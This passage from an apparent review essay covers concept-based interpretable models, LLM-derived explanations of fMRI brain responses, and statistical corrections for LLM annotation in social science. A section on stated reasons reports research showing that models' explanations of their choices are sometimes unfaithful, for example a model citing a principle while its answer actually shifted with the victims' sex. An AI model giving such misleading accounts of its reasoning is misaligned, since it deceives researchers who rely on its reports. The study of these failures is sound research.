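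The loss in accuracy depends on the task. *AnyBottle* (2026) reports a model that sorted news articles by topic using about 94 concepts. It was right 90.4 percent of the time, only 0.2 percentage points less than the opaque model it imitated. But news topics are easy to put into words, and 94 concepts are a lot for a person to keep track of.

Evidence on hate speech is more mixed. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) describes adjective-based concept models that beat a fine-tuned transformer on four of five data sets, but it attributes part of the improvement to transformer embeddings, which are opaque. A larger fine-tuned transformer had the best average score. The paper also notes that concept models usually did worse in earlier research, because a list of concepts always leaves out some of the text.

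Madsen and colleagues, who work at the company Guide Labs, built concepts into a whole language model, Steerling-8B. They labelled its training text with over 33,000 concepts and designed the model so that

output score = sum of the concepts' contributions + remainder,

where the remainder is whatever no named concept accounts for. Its average benchmark score was within about 10 percent of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In experiments at different scales, the cost of adding concepts stayed small and did not grow with the amount of computation. This is encouraging, but all these models are far smaller than the leading LLMs.

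A model with a readable structure can still contain a hidden shortcut. Madsen and colleagues describe "concept leakage", in which a concept's score contains information not covered by its name. For example, a score labelled "sports" may also encode gender. The reader then misunderstands the calculation even though the arithmetic is correct.

In *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce leakage in a model that identifies acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition, from hospital records. They had an LLM answer yes-or-no questions about the notes of 1,953 patients, such as whether the patient had pneumonia, and added the answers to concepts based on laboratory values. The resulting model performed 8 to 10 percent better than existing methods. The researchers also found that carefully chosen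 clinical measurements can act as shortcuts if they are too close to the definition of the diagnosis.

They argue that the notes carry less risk of leakage because doctors wrote them independently of the labels. But the clinician who assigned the labels had read the notes, and one of the LLM's questions was whether the patient seemed to have the syndrome. The answer is readable and helps prediction, but a doctor learns nothing about the disease from it.

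A readable model therefore solves only part of the problem of discovery. Researchers can see from the fatigue classifier's weights that it relies on predictable wording, but not whether the wording was predictable because the doctor was tired, used a template or saw an ordinary patient.

Before the fatigue score can count as knowledge about tiredness, researchers have to disclose how they defined the label and which parts of the notes they used, so that others can look for shortcuts. They then have to look for shortcuts themselves by holding the shift, the template text and the patient's condition constant, and by testing the score at another hospital against a direct measure of tiredness. If the classifier is opaque, its explanation also has to hold across many retrained versions. Retraining cannot replace the search for shortcuts, because every version trained on the same notes may learn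 the same shortcut.

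## Brain responses to language: testing an explanation with a new experiment

Hsu and colleagues had to work with notes that doctors had already written, and could not keep doctors awake to test how their notes would change. Researchers who study language in the brain, however, can write a new text and scan people as they read it. Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) did this in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* to test explanations drawn from an opaque model. *Nature Neuroscience* has accepted the paper, according to Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments*.

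### Predicting a brain scan from a story

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood, which rises a few seconds after neurons in an area become more active. A scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels. In this study, each voxel was 2.6 millimetres wide, large enough to hold hundreds of thousands of neurons. Three people each listened to about 20 hours of stories while the scanner measured each voxel every two seconds.

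The researchers ran transcripts of the stories through LLaMA, an open-weight LLM, and recorded its internal state at each word. For each voxel they then fitted an encoding model, a regression that predicts the voxel's response from these states:

predicted response at time t = w₁·x(t − 2) + w₂·x(t − 4) + w₃·x(t − 6) + w₄·x(t − 8).

Here x(t) is the list of numbers that describes LLaMA's state for the words spoken around second t, and each w is a list of weights. The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the products. The four delays account for the blood's slow response.

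On held-out stories, the correlation between predicted and measured responses averaged only 0.13 over all voxels, but it exceeded 0.7 for many of them.

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues showed in *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* (2025) that some influential results of this kind are spurious. Brain responses change slowly, so measurements a few seconds apart are similar. If researchers randomly divide the measurements into training and test data, most test measurements have a close neighbour in the training data, and a model can score well without learning anything about language. Hadidi and colleagues found that simple signals, such as the number of words per second, could compete with trained LLMs on the data they examined. *Open reviews* (2025) points out that the random splits affect one thread of papers. Antonello and colleagues avoided the problem by testing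 on whole stories, and in their data word rate alone gave a correlation of only 0.03.

Even a valid encoding model does not show what a voxel responds to. One layer of an LLM mixes information about vocabulary, grammar, meaning and context. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) explains that any combination of these may produce the encoding model's prediction. For models trained on speech, *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* (Mesgarani, 2026) found that simple features of speech account for most of the match with brain responses.

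### From a model to a phrase, and from a phrase to a story

To find out what a voxel's encoding model responds to, Antonello and colleagues calculated its predicted response to the one-, two- and three-word phrases in the stories. They gave GPT-4 a random 30 of the 50 phrases with the highest predictions and asked for a common theme. GPT-4 proposed five candidates and wrote new phrases to fit each one. The researchers kept the candidate whose phrases had the highest predicted response, which for one voxel was "food preparation". Word attribution would only have scored the words in an existing text, whereas researchers can also use a theme to predict which new texts will produce a high response.

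So far, the phrase describes only the encoding model, and GPT-4 can probably find a theme in almost any 30 phrases. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner. Some voxels appeared to respond to human emotions because the analysis did not correct for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues warn that methods for interpreting AI models can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

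Antonello and colleagues therefore tested the phrases on the brain itself. They had GPT-4 write stories one paragraph at a time, with each paragraph continuing the plot but focusing on a different voxel's explanation. A story had 17 paragraphs, one for each voxel under test in that person. The same three people then read the new stories in the scanner, at roughly the pace of conversation. For each voxel, the researchers calculated

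rise = average response to its own paragraph − average response to the other 16 paragraphs.

The other paragraphs serve as controls. They come from the same story, so a voxel that responds equally to any engaging prose will not show a rise.

### How many explanations the scans confirmed

| Target | Participants | Explanations tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single voxels | 3 | 51 | 41 rose |
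| Known brain regions | 1 | 8 | 8 rose significantly |
| Candidate prefrontal areas, first person | 1 | 73 | 47 rose significantly |
| Candidate prefrontal areas, second person | 1 | 128 | 21 rose significantly |

The 41 voxels are 80 percent of those tested, but this counts responses that rose by any amount, and about half of the tested voxels would have shown a rise by chance even if the explanations were worthless. The average rise is better evidence because it was statistically significant in each of the three people. It was about 0.2 standard deviations of a voxel's normal variation, and the researchers estimate that the method could have achieved at most 0.4 to 0.7 for most voxels. In the person who read the most stories, the response rose by 0.79 in the voxel for "measurements" and by 0.60 in the one for "food preparation", but fell slightly in those for "surprise" and "emotion".

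These voxels were also the most promising. The researchers had produced explanations for 1,500 voxels, taken the 40 most stable in each person, and hand-picked 17 with varied explanations. To measure stability, they built a second encoding model for each voxel from another LLM, OPT, and compared the two models' predictions for the same phrases. If the models predict that different phrases excite a voxel, at least one of them is wrong. Even within this selected group, responses rose more in the more stable voxels, and stability was the best predictor of success. In the person who read the most stories, responses also tended to rise more in voxels whose encoding models better predicted responses to the new stories (a correlation of 0.5).

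Antonello and colleagues conclude that the failures usually come from the encoding models, since a model can predict held-out stories well and still be wrong about what a voxel responds to. GPT-4's paragraphs do not seem to be the main cause. An LLM judged that they fitted their explanations, and how closely they fitted had almost no relation to the outcome. The encoding models also predicted a rise for most paragraphs. But the writing had some influence, because one version of the instructions to GPT-4 produced noticeably larger rises than another.

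For the eight known regions, the researchers looked for phrases that raised the average predicted response of a region's voxels. Several results matched what neuroscientists already knew. For the extrastriate body area, for example, they found "body parts". But for the occipital face area, which is named for its response to faces, they found "personal growth and reflection", and the region's response to the paragraph on that theme also rose significantly. A phrase can therefore pass the test without describing what a region is best known for.

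### Telling similar regions apart

Three of the eight regions respond to places: the retrosplenial cortex, the parahippocampal place area and the occipital place area. At first, the paragraph written for any one of them raised the response in all three. The researchers then searched for phrases predicted to produce a high response in one region and a low response in the other two. For the retrosplenial cortex, this narrowed the explanation from "travel and location names" to "location names".

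Place names and directions often occur together in ordinary stories, so their effects are hard to separate. GPT-4 could write one paragraph with place names but no directions, and another with the reverse. The retrosplenial cortex responded more strongly to place names, such as Tokyo, than the parahippocampal and occipital place areas did. The phrase "unappetizing foods" distinguished the parahippocampal place area from the other two regions, but it hardly describes what the region does. The phrase for the occipital place area raised the response in all three regions. In a second person, the researchers were able to separate all three.

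They also used the method to look for differences among the five regions of the language network, which some neuroscientists consider functionally indistinguishable from one another. They found no paragraph that raised the response of one region while lowering the average response of the others, and took this as strong support for that view.

That conclusion depends on how good the search was. *Back to the Feature*, which uses recordings from electrodes in the brain, argues that such uniformity is partly an artefact of LLM representations that mix several concepts. It separated the concepts with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and found that different regions relied on different features. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) also used SAE features, to predict fMRI responses in eight people listening to sentences, but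 found that regions mostly shared the same features. Features chosen for a voxel in one language region predicted responses in other regions almost as well as they predicted responses elsewhere in the same region (0.50 against 0.51).

However, Lepori and colleagues also found that the frontal regions responded largely to how unexpected the words were, while the temporal regions depended more on content. The regions may therefore share features but weight them differently. A search for paragraphs on different subjects could easily miss this difference.

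### New areas in the prefrontal cortex

The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, may contain many small specialised areas that vary in position from person to person, so studies that average over a group can miss them. Antonello and colleagues divided the prefrontal cortex of two people into hundreds of small circular candidate areas and kept those with stable explanations. They sorted the explanations into four themes: one person recognising or noticing another, dialogue, times of day, and measurements.

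When the two people read stories on these themes, 64 percent of the candidate areas responded as predicted in one person but only 16 percent in the other. The counts also overstate the number of separate discoveries. The first person had 582 candidates of about 1,000 voxels each, which adds up to several times as many voxels as the whole cortex contains. The candidates must therefore overlap heavily, and neighbouring ones will often respond as predicted together.

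More convincingly, the areas for each theme were in similar places in both people. Phrases such as "my friends saw me" activated a small area in the middle of the prefrontal cortex, within a broad region that earlier research had linked to understanding other people's minds. Mentions of times, such as "one o'clock", activated an area that earlier research had linked to calculation. The third person could not return for this experiment, so these areas still need testing in more people.

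### Why a new experiment supports a stronger claim

Held-out stories test whether an encoding model predicts responses to text in which concepts occur together in the usual way. Suppose the cooking scenes in the original stories nearly always involved families talking. A voxel that responds to family talk would then appear to respond to food in both the training and held-out stories. An experimenter can separate the two possibilities by measuring the voxel's response to a new story about a cook who works alone. Nobody had this kind of control over the concepts in the Upworthy headlines.

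The experiment also tests the wording of the explanation. Movva and colleagues needed a bound on how much predictive signal a name could lose, but here a bad explanation leads to the wrong story, and the voxel will probably not respond. However, the instructions to GPT-4 in this experiment also included some of the phrases with the highest predicted responses, so the stories drew on more than the explanation. In other voxels that had received the same explanation, responses rose by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.19 in the target voxels, which suggests that the explanation accounts for much of the increase.

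A confirmed phrase is still a claim about what a brain area responds to, not about how the brain processes language. It can constrain hypotheses about mechanisms but cannot identify a mechanism. In *No country for old linguists*, Murphy (2026) makes the same argument about similarities between LLMs and brains.

### When a story changes several things at once

A paragraph about food preparation probably mentions more household objects and hand movements than one about death or laughter, and the voxel might be responding to those. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Specificity*, studied this problem with images. For each of 260 concepts, they edited images to remove the concept while changing as little else as possible. They also generated images of related concepts, such as a beach or a wave for "person surfing". In about 70 percent of cases, the brain region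 that an earlier method had found for a concept responded no more to that concept than to the most difficult alternatives. The supposed surfing region probably responded to water, people or body posture.

That figure may not apply to stories. It comes from a model's predictions of one person's responses to images, and from a deliberately strict comparison with the most difficult alternatives. The test with stories is much easier, because a voxel only has to respond more to its own paragraph than it does, on average, to 16 paragraphs on mostly different subjects. A stricter test would change only the concept, for example by having the same character repair a bicycle in the kitchen instead of making soup.

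Some of Antonello and colleagues' experiments come closer to this. They separated place names from directions and wrote paragraphs about relationships that contained no dialogue. They also combined the explanations of two voxels in one paragraph, and both voxels generally responded, so the effect of a concept does not depend entirely on what usually accompanies it.

### When a phrase is too narrow, too broad or incomplete

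One voxel's explanation was "birthdays", and its response rose for the birthday paragraph. Antonello and colleagues doubt that the brain has an area for birthdays and suggest that the voxel may respond to social gatherings in general. The experiment could not distinguish these explanations, because a birthday party is also a social gathering. Lepori and colleagues' results support the broader interpretation. When they used an SAE whose features run from general to specific, the 128 most general of its 32,000 features were disproportionately useful for predicting responses in language areas. However, they note that each voxel averages over many neurons, which may hide finer distinctions.

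To decide between the two explanations, researchers need texts for which the explanations make different predictions, such as texts about a birthday spent alone and a wedding. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) automates the choice of psychology experiments that distinguish between theories in this way. Two LLM agents each start with a theory written as a computer program and propose experiments whose results their own theory should predict better than the other agent's. The system simulates the results under both theories and accepts an experiment only if the predictions clearly differ.

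An explanation such as "birthdays" must be turned into numbers before it can predict brain responses. *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience* (Singh, Antonello and colleagues, 2025) does this by turning explanations into yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the input mention time?". LLMs answer the questions for each short stretch of a story, and the encoding model uses the answers in place of the LLM's internal states. With only 35 questions, the new model predicted brain responses about 12 percent better than one based on LLaMA's internal states.

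This weakens the case for starting with an opaque encoding model, since a readable one can predict better. But the readable model still depends on opaque ones. GPT-4 wrote many of the 606 questions from which the researchers chose the 35, and LLMs must answer them correctly. Singh and colleagues also tested the 35 questions with generative causal testing in one person. For 33 of them, the areas that the model associated with the question tended to respond more to stories about it. The average correlation between the model's predictions and measured responses across the cortex was only 0.16, although it reached 0.43 in the best-predicted 1 percent of voxels.

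Many voxels probably respond to more than one thing. In Antonello and colleagues' data, encoding models that used a single yes-or-no question predicted responses only about half as well as the full models. When the researchers tested two explanations for the same voxel, usually only one raised the voxel's response. They therefore present a confirmed phrase as a partial description of what a voxel responds to.

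Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, grade several interpretation methods on five criteria. Although Yu helped develop generative causal testing, they give it the top grade on only one criterion, testing explanations with new experiments. They warn that an LLM's summary may oversimplify or invent a theme, and note that the researchers did not have experts judge the explanations blind or try the method on many data sets. They also consider its success rate lower than the 80 percent achieved by a method for finding gene interactions, though in one of the studies behind that figure, the rate was four out of five.

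An explanation of what a brain area responds to has to be precise enough to design a new experiment from. "Places" is too vague, but a writer given "place names, without directions" knows what to include and what to omit. Researchers have to settle on the explanation before the scan, publish the stories and the instructions that produced them, and report how they chose the areas and which explanations failed. The encoding model and the LLM that wrote the stories can then remain opaque, because another laboratory can write its own stories from the explanation and test them on other people.

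## Language models as annotators in social research

Antonello and colleagues could check an LLM's explanation against a brain scan, which measures the response independently of the LLM. Much social research has no such independent measurement, because the LLM's labels are the data. To find out whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour manifestos, a political scientist used to have trained assistants label every sentence. She can now give an LLM a codebook, the written rules for each category, and get thousands of labels in an afternoon. Her finding comes from comparing those labels, including any that are wrong.

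Using language models as annotators is popular. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers on the practice and found that 85 recommended it, at least under some conditions, but 48 of those did not address validating the model. Baumann and colleagues set out to measure how often the choice of model or prompt changes a finding, as Ludwig and colleagues had warned it could.

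### How often the labels change the conclusion

The researchers collected 37 annotation tasks, such as detecting hate speech or a tweet's stance, from 21 published data sets that already had human labels. They had 18 LLMs label the texts, using five to seven prompts per task, and obtained 13 million labels. They drew up 2,361 hypotheses, each about a difference between two groups of texts. Some groups came from the original data, such as male and female authors, while others depended on a keyword, such as tweets with and without "Trump". The researchers tested every hypothesis with the human labels and with each set of LLM labels, and counted how often the conclusions differed. They use "LLM hacking" for any wrong conclusion that results from the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not the researcher intended it.

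| Source of labels | False differences | Missed differences | Differences in the wrong direction | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The first column of percentages covers hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two cover hypotheses where they did. The overall risk gives both kinds of hypothesis equal weight. Even the best model, GPT-4o, led to the wrong conclusion almost a third of the time. Missed differences were the most common error for every model. When GPT-4o found a real difference in the right direction, its estimate of the size was off by 41 percent on average.

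The equal weighting matters little for GPT-4o, since its risk would be 26 percent if no hypothesis were true and 36 percent if all were. The 0.05 significance threshold matters more. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the LLM's give 0.06, the conclusion counts as wrong although the two results hardly differ. Errors were most common near the threshold, where the rate approached 70 percent, but they remained common far from it. The models tested are also old. Moving from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters reduced Llama's risk by only 5 percentage points, but nobody has repeated the whole study with the much stronger models of 2026.

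A dishonest researcher could distort results far more by choosing the model and prompt that give the desired answer. For 94 percent of hypotheses where there was no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. Where there was a real difference, some combination reversed its direction in 68 percent of cases. These rates are high partly because many combinations were tried, but even with only the seven best models, some combination produced a false difference for 70 percent of hypotheses.

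Whether a prompt was detailed or included examples accounted for almost none of the variation in errors that the researchers could explain. The task mattered much more, with the risk of error as low as 5 percent for detecting humour but above 65 percent for some models on political ideology and factual accuracy.

### Why accurate labels can produce a false finding

Suppose a researcher uses an LLM to find personal attacks in 1,000 speeches from each of two parties, and trained coders would find them in 20 percent of each party's speeches. The LLM labels the first party's speeches perfectly. The second party's speakers are more sarcastic, and the LLM wrongly labels 80 of their harmless speeches as attacks. Overall, 96 percent of its labels are correct. However, they show attacks in 20 percent of the first party's speeches and 28 percent of the second's, a gap more than four times its standard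 error. Labelling more speeches would shrink the standard error but not remove the false gap, so the gap would look even stronger statistically.

Errors unrelated to party do less harm. If the LLM mislabels a random tenth of the speeches from each party, true rates of 20 and 30 percent become 26 and 34 percent, so a real difference of 10 points shrinks to 8. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) draws the same distinction and notes that standard methods can correct this kind of shrinkage.

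Random errors can therefore explain many of the missed differences that Baumann and colleagues found, but not the false differences. Purely random labels produced a false difference only 8 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for GPT-4o. This suggests that the LLMs' errors were related to the groups being compared. On one task, labels with an F1 score of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

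*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation in which the labels were 90 percent accurate, but the 95 percent confidence intervals based on them contained the true value only 40 percent of the time. In a real collection of texts, an LLM's labels were 78 percent accurate, and the resulting estimate of the share of misinformation was off by 9 percentage points. The confidence intervals contained the true share less than 1 percent of the time.

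### Correcting the labels with a random human sample

Researchers often have people code some of the texts anyway, to measure the model's accuracy. Egami and colleagues use these human labels to correct the finding itself, in a method they call design-based supervised learning. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, present a closely related method. In the simplest case, the researcher wants to know how common something is, and the correction is

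corrected share = model's share in all texts + (human share in the sample − model's share in the sample).

Suppose the LLM labels 30 percent of 20,000 speeches as attacks. The researcher draws 500 of the speeches at random and has people code them. The LLM labelled 31 percent of these 500 as attacks, but the coders find attacks in only 25 percent. The LLM's figure is 6 points too high in the sample, so the corrected share for all the speeches is 30 + (25 − 31), or 24 percent. This is lower than the coders' 25 percent because the method adjusts for the sample having a slightly larger share of speeches that the LLM labels as attacks.

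The margin of error for a 95 percent confidence interval is

1.96 × √(variance of (model − human) ÷ n + variance of the model's labels ÷ N),

where n is the number of hand-coded texts and N is the number of all texts. If the coders and the LLM disagree about 50 of the 500 speeches, the margin is 2.8 points. The 500 human labels alone would give 25 percent with a margin of 3.8 points, and the researcher would need about 920 of them to match the corrected estimate. The LLM's labels alone would give 30 percent with a margin of only 0.6 points, which is very precise and probably wrong.

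To compare two parties, she can correct each party's share separately. In the example with sarcastic speeches, the coders would find no excess in the first party's sample and an excess of about 8 points in the second's. The correction would remove most or all of the false gap.

Egami and colleagues generalise this to regressions by correcting each text's label:

corrected label = prediction + (human label − prediction) ÷ probability of being in the sample.

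The second term applies only to hand-coded texts. The prediction comes from a small additional model, trained on the hand-coded texts to predict the human label from the LLM's label and other facts about the text. To avoid circularity, the method never uses a text's own human label to make the prediction for that text. When the researcher samples 500 of 20,000 speeches, each speech has a 1 in 40 chance of being hand-coded, so each error found in the sample counts 40 times. If the prediction is 0 and the human label is 1, the corrected label is 40. That value is meaningless for the individual speech, but the errors average out correctly across the collection. This holds however biased the LLM is, so the researcher does not need to know how it produced its labels.

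### What the correction costs and assumes

The obvious drawback is that people must still code some texts by hand. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* suggests that experts code 5 to 10 percent of the texts. But according to the formula, the margin depends mostly on the number of hand-coded texts, not their share. Five percent of 1,000 texts is 50, which is probably too few, while 5 percent of 100,000 is 5,000, which may be more than the researcher needs. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for calculating in advance how many texts to hand-code.

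A poor model can also make the corrected estimate less precise than one based on the human labels alone. If the coders and the LLM disagreed about 130 of the 500 speeches instead of 50, with the same averages, the margin would rise from 2.8 to 4.5 points. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a weight estimated from the data. A weight of 1 gives the original correction, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels.

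Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, tested this with more recent models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and the open-weight Qwen3-32B. They estimated how the share of hate speech differs between social media platforms, using 300 hand-coded comments. Estimates from the human labels alone had a typical error of 5.2 percentage points. Simple correction of the LLMs' labels increased the error to between 5.7 and 6.3 points, while the method of Egami and colleagues reduced it slightly, to 4.8 or 4.9.

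On reports of protests, the uncorrected LLM labels gave the most accurate estimates, with typical errors of 3.4 to 4.0 points. The corrected estimates had errors of 4.3 points or more, because a correction based on a few hundred texts adds random error. If a model's labels are good enough, correcting them makes the estimate less accurate. But a researcher needs human labels to know whether they are good enough, and without correction her confidence intervals do not account for the LLM's bias.

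Wang and Li also found an easy improvement, which was to ask each LLM for the probability of every category instead of a single label. An LLM might, for example, give a doubtful case a 55 percent probability of being hate speech. Using these probabilities reduced the error of the simple correction by 3 to 21 percent and the error of Egami and colleagues' method by 0.6 to 4 percent. The probabilities do not have to be accurate, since the human sample corrects them too.

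Researchers disagree about whether corrected LLM labels are better than a human sample alone. Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of combining human and LLM labels. Mixing them without correction left the rate of false differences at 30 percent or more. Correction lowered it to about 5 percent with as few as 100 human labels, but raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. On average, 1,000 human labels with no LLM gave the lowest overall risk, about 20 percent.

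In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable result. On four data sets, both corrections gave estimates closer to the right values, on average, than the human sample alone did. They started from 200 human labels because the methods became unstable with fewer. The method of Egami and colleagues usually did better than that of Angelopoulos and colleagues, but on a set of misinformation texts it did worse than the human labels alone, and the researchers could not explain why.

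The two studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Baumann and colleagues checked whether a result crossed the threshold for significance, while Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues measured how far an estimate was from the right value. A modest gain in precision will often be too little to make a small effect significant. A researcher with a few hundred human labels can therefore expect some benefit from adding an LLM, but she can't count on it for her own data. The stronger argument for correction is that it prevents false discoveries, but using the human labels alone does that too.

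Both methods assume that the researcher draws the hand-coded texts at random, with known probabilities. She may sample difficult texts more often if she records how much more often, but she can't pick the ones that look interesting. The sample must also come from the collection she is studying, so coding last year's speeches does not correct this year's labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues also assume that the model is independent of the hand-coded data. If she tries ten prompts on the sample and keeps the one that agrees best with the coders, its error on the sample will understate its error on the other texts. She should choose her prompt using different texts.

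### How far human labels can serve as the standard

The correction moves the estimate towards what the human coders would have found, so it is only as good as their coding. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the example of a codebook for identifying claims of credit. It reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The original coders reached 0.78 after several rounds of training, while independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. Much of what the original coders had agreed on was evidently not in the written rules, so an LLM given only those rules would not have received it either.

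Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, question whether human labels should take precedence. They chose one concept from each of 14 political science studies and had three doctoral students and 13 LLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, label 100 texts per study. Apart from one older, weaker model, the LLMs agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another. The LLMs also disagreed most about the texts that divided the students. When the researchers clarified a vague codebook, agreement improved among people and between people and LLMs.

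The three students were the researchers themselves. They worked from codebooks they had drafted with GPT-5.5's help, although three original codebooks gave similar results. The study is good evidence that an LLM is not necessarily wrong when it disagrees with one coder, but it does not show that correction is unnecessary. An LLM could agree with each coder as often as the coders agree with each other and still be biased in one direction on one party's speeches, as coders can be too. Baumann and colleagues found no relation between how well people agreed on a task and how often LLM labels led to wrong conclusions about it, but they had removed texts on which the coders disagreed.

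A human-labelled sample also establishes what the researcher means by a category. Codebooks often define a familiar word in an unusual way, and an LLM may apply the usual meaning. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues tested this in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) by swapping definitions between labels, so that "rally" might carry the definition of another kind of protest. An LLM that followed the codebook would swap its answers too. On reports of protests, the small open-weight model Mistral-7B gave the label that fitted the new definition 11 percent of the time and kept the original label 56 percent of the time. Further training on human-labelled examples made models more likely to keep the original labels and did not reliably make them follow the definitions.

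Larger models may follow definitions better, and a swapped codebook is stranger than one a researcher would write. But the result shows how a model can score well on existing labels without applying the written rules. If a researcher then changes a definition, the old score doesn't measure how accurate the new labels are. To measure that, she needs people who understand the new definition to code a sample.

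### Whether the model's stated reasons can replace the human check

Researchers could check an LLM's labels with less effort by reading the reason it gives for each one, but only if that reason faithfully describes what led to the label. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) casts doubt on whether such reasons are faithful, because an LLM generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about that process. Asking for an explanation can also make the answers worse.

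Some LLMs write out their reasoning before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in such reasoning without planting misleading hints in the questions. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that require opposite answers and justifies it with a different argument each time. Models built to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

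The best evidence in favour of stated reasons comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 LLMs short descriptions of people and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease. Other LLMs then predicted each model's answer for a slightly different patient, with and without its explanation of the first answer. The score is

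(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it).

If predictions are right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the explanation adds 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, for a score of 30 percent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 percent. A model's own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that its explanations contain some information about it that other models lack.

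However, between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A researcher who read only the first explanation would have concluded that the sex of the victims did not affect the choice.

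Even perfectly faithful reasons would not replace the human-checked sample. Suppose the LLM truthfully reports that it labelled a sarcastic speech as an attack because the speaker called an opponent "a genius". Someone still has to read the speech to see that the label is wrong, and has to do the same for a random selection of speeches from both parties to find out whether the errors are balanced, which amounts to doing the human check. Stated reasons are more useful earlier, when a researcher is revising the codebook and wants to find which rule might be causing trouble.

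### What a closed model withholds

A researcher who publishes a finding based on LLM labels should also let others repeat the labelling. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes three obstacles to this when the model is closed.

Providers do not always announce when they update a model, and the same name can refer to several versions. Results on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60 percent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Providers also retire old models. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available, so nobody can repeat research that used them.

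The provider of a language model may add its own instructions to the user's prompt, filter the output, search the web or run hidden reasoning steps. Researchers who see only the final answer cannot tell whether the model or one of these additions produced it. If a filter blocks hateful texts, for example, a study of hate speech could lose the texts it needs.

Finally, providers withhold probabilities and internal states. An LLM calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, but most closed services return only the generated text or a few of the probabilities. Wang and Li asked for probabilities in their prompts, but the model generates these as text, and Michaelov and colleagues point out that they may not match the probabilities it calculates.

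How much these obstacles matter depends on what the researcher wants to conclude:

| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Produce solutions that others can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate how a model behaves | Only in principle, if versions are stable | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle, if it is also clear which component is responsible | Yes |
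| Explain a model from its behaviour | Only in principle, if the provider also releases the withheld information | Yes |
| Explain a model from its internal workings | No | Sometimes, but may also require training data or code |

Mathematical proofs belong in the second row, so using a closed model did no harm there. Annotation does not fit neatly into any row, because the researcher wants to learn about the speeches, not the model. If she publishes the labels and corrects them using a random sample of speeches labeled by people, her estimate for those 20,000 speeches is sound even if the provider later retires the model.

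A model update can still make the correction invalid. Suppose the researcher labels the 500 sampled speeches in March and the rest in June, and the provider updates the model in between. The 6-point error she measured applies to the March version, so subtracting it from the June labels may make them less accurate. She avoids this by labelling all the speeches in one run before drawing the sample. Applying her method to next year's speeches requires the same model version or a new sample labelled by humans.

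Open weights solve the versioning problem if the researcher keeps a copy of the model and records her software and hardware, which can also affect the output. They do not guarantee that the labels measure the right concept, or show whether the model saw the texts and their published labels in training. Michaelov and colleagues recommend using an open-weight model wherever possible, and argue that better reported performance is not a sufficient reason to choose a closed one. For annotation, the loss in performance may be small. In the study by Baumann and colleagues, the open-weight Qwen2.5-32B had an overall risk of 31.5 percent, compared with 31.2 percent for GPT-4o.

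### Approximating a closed model with a readable one

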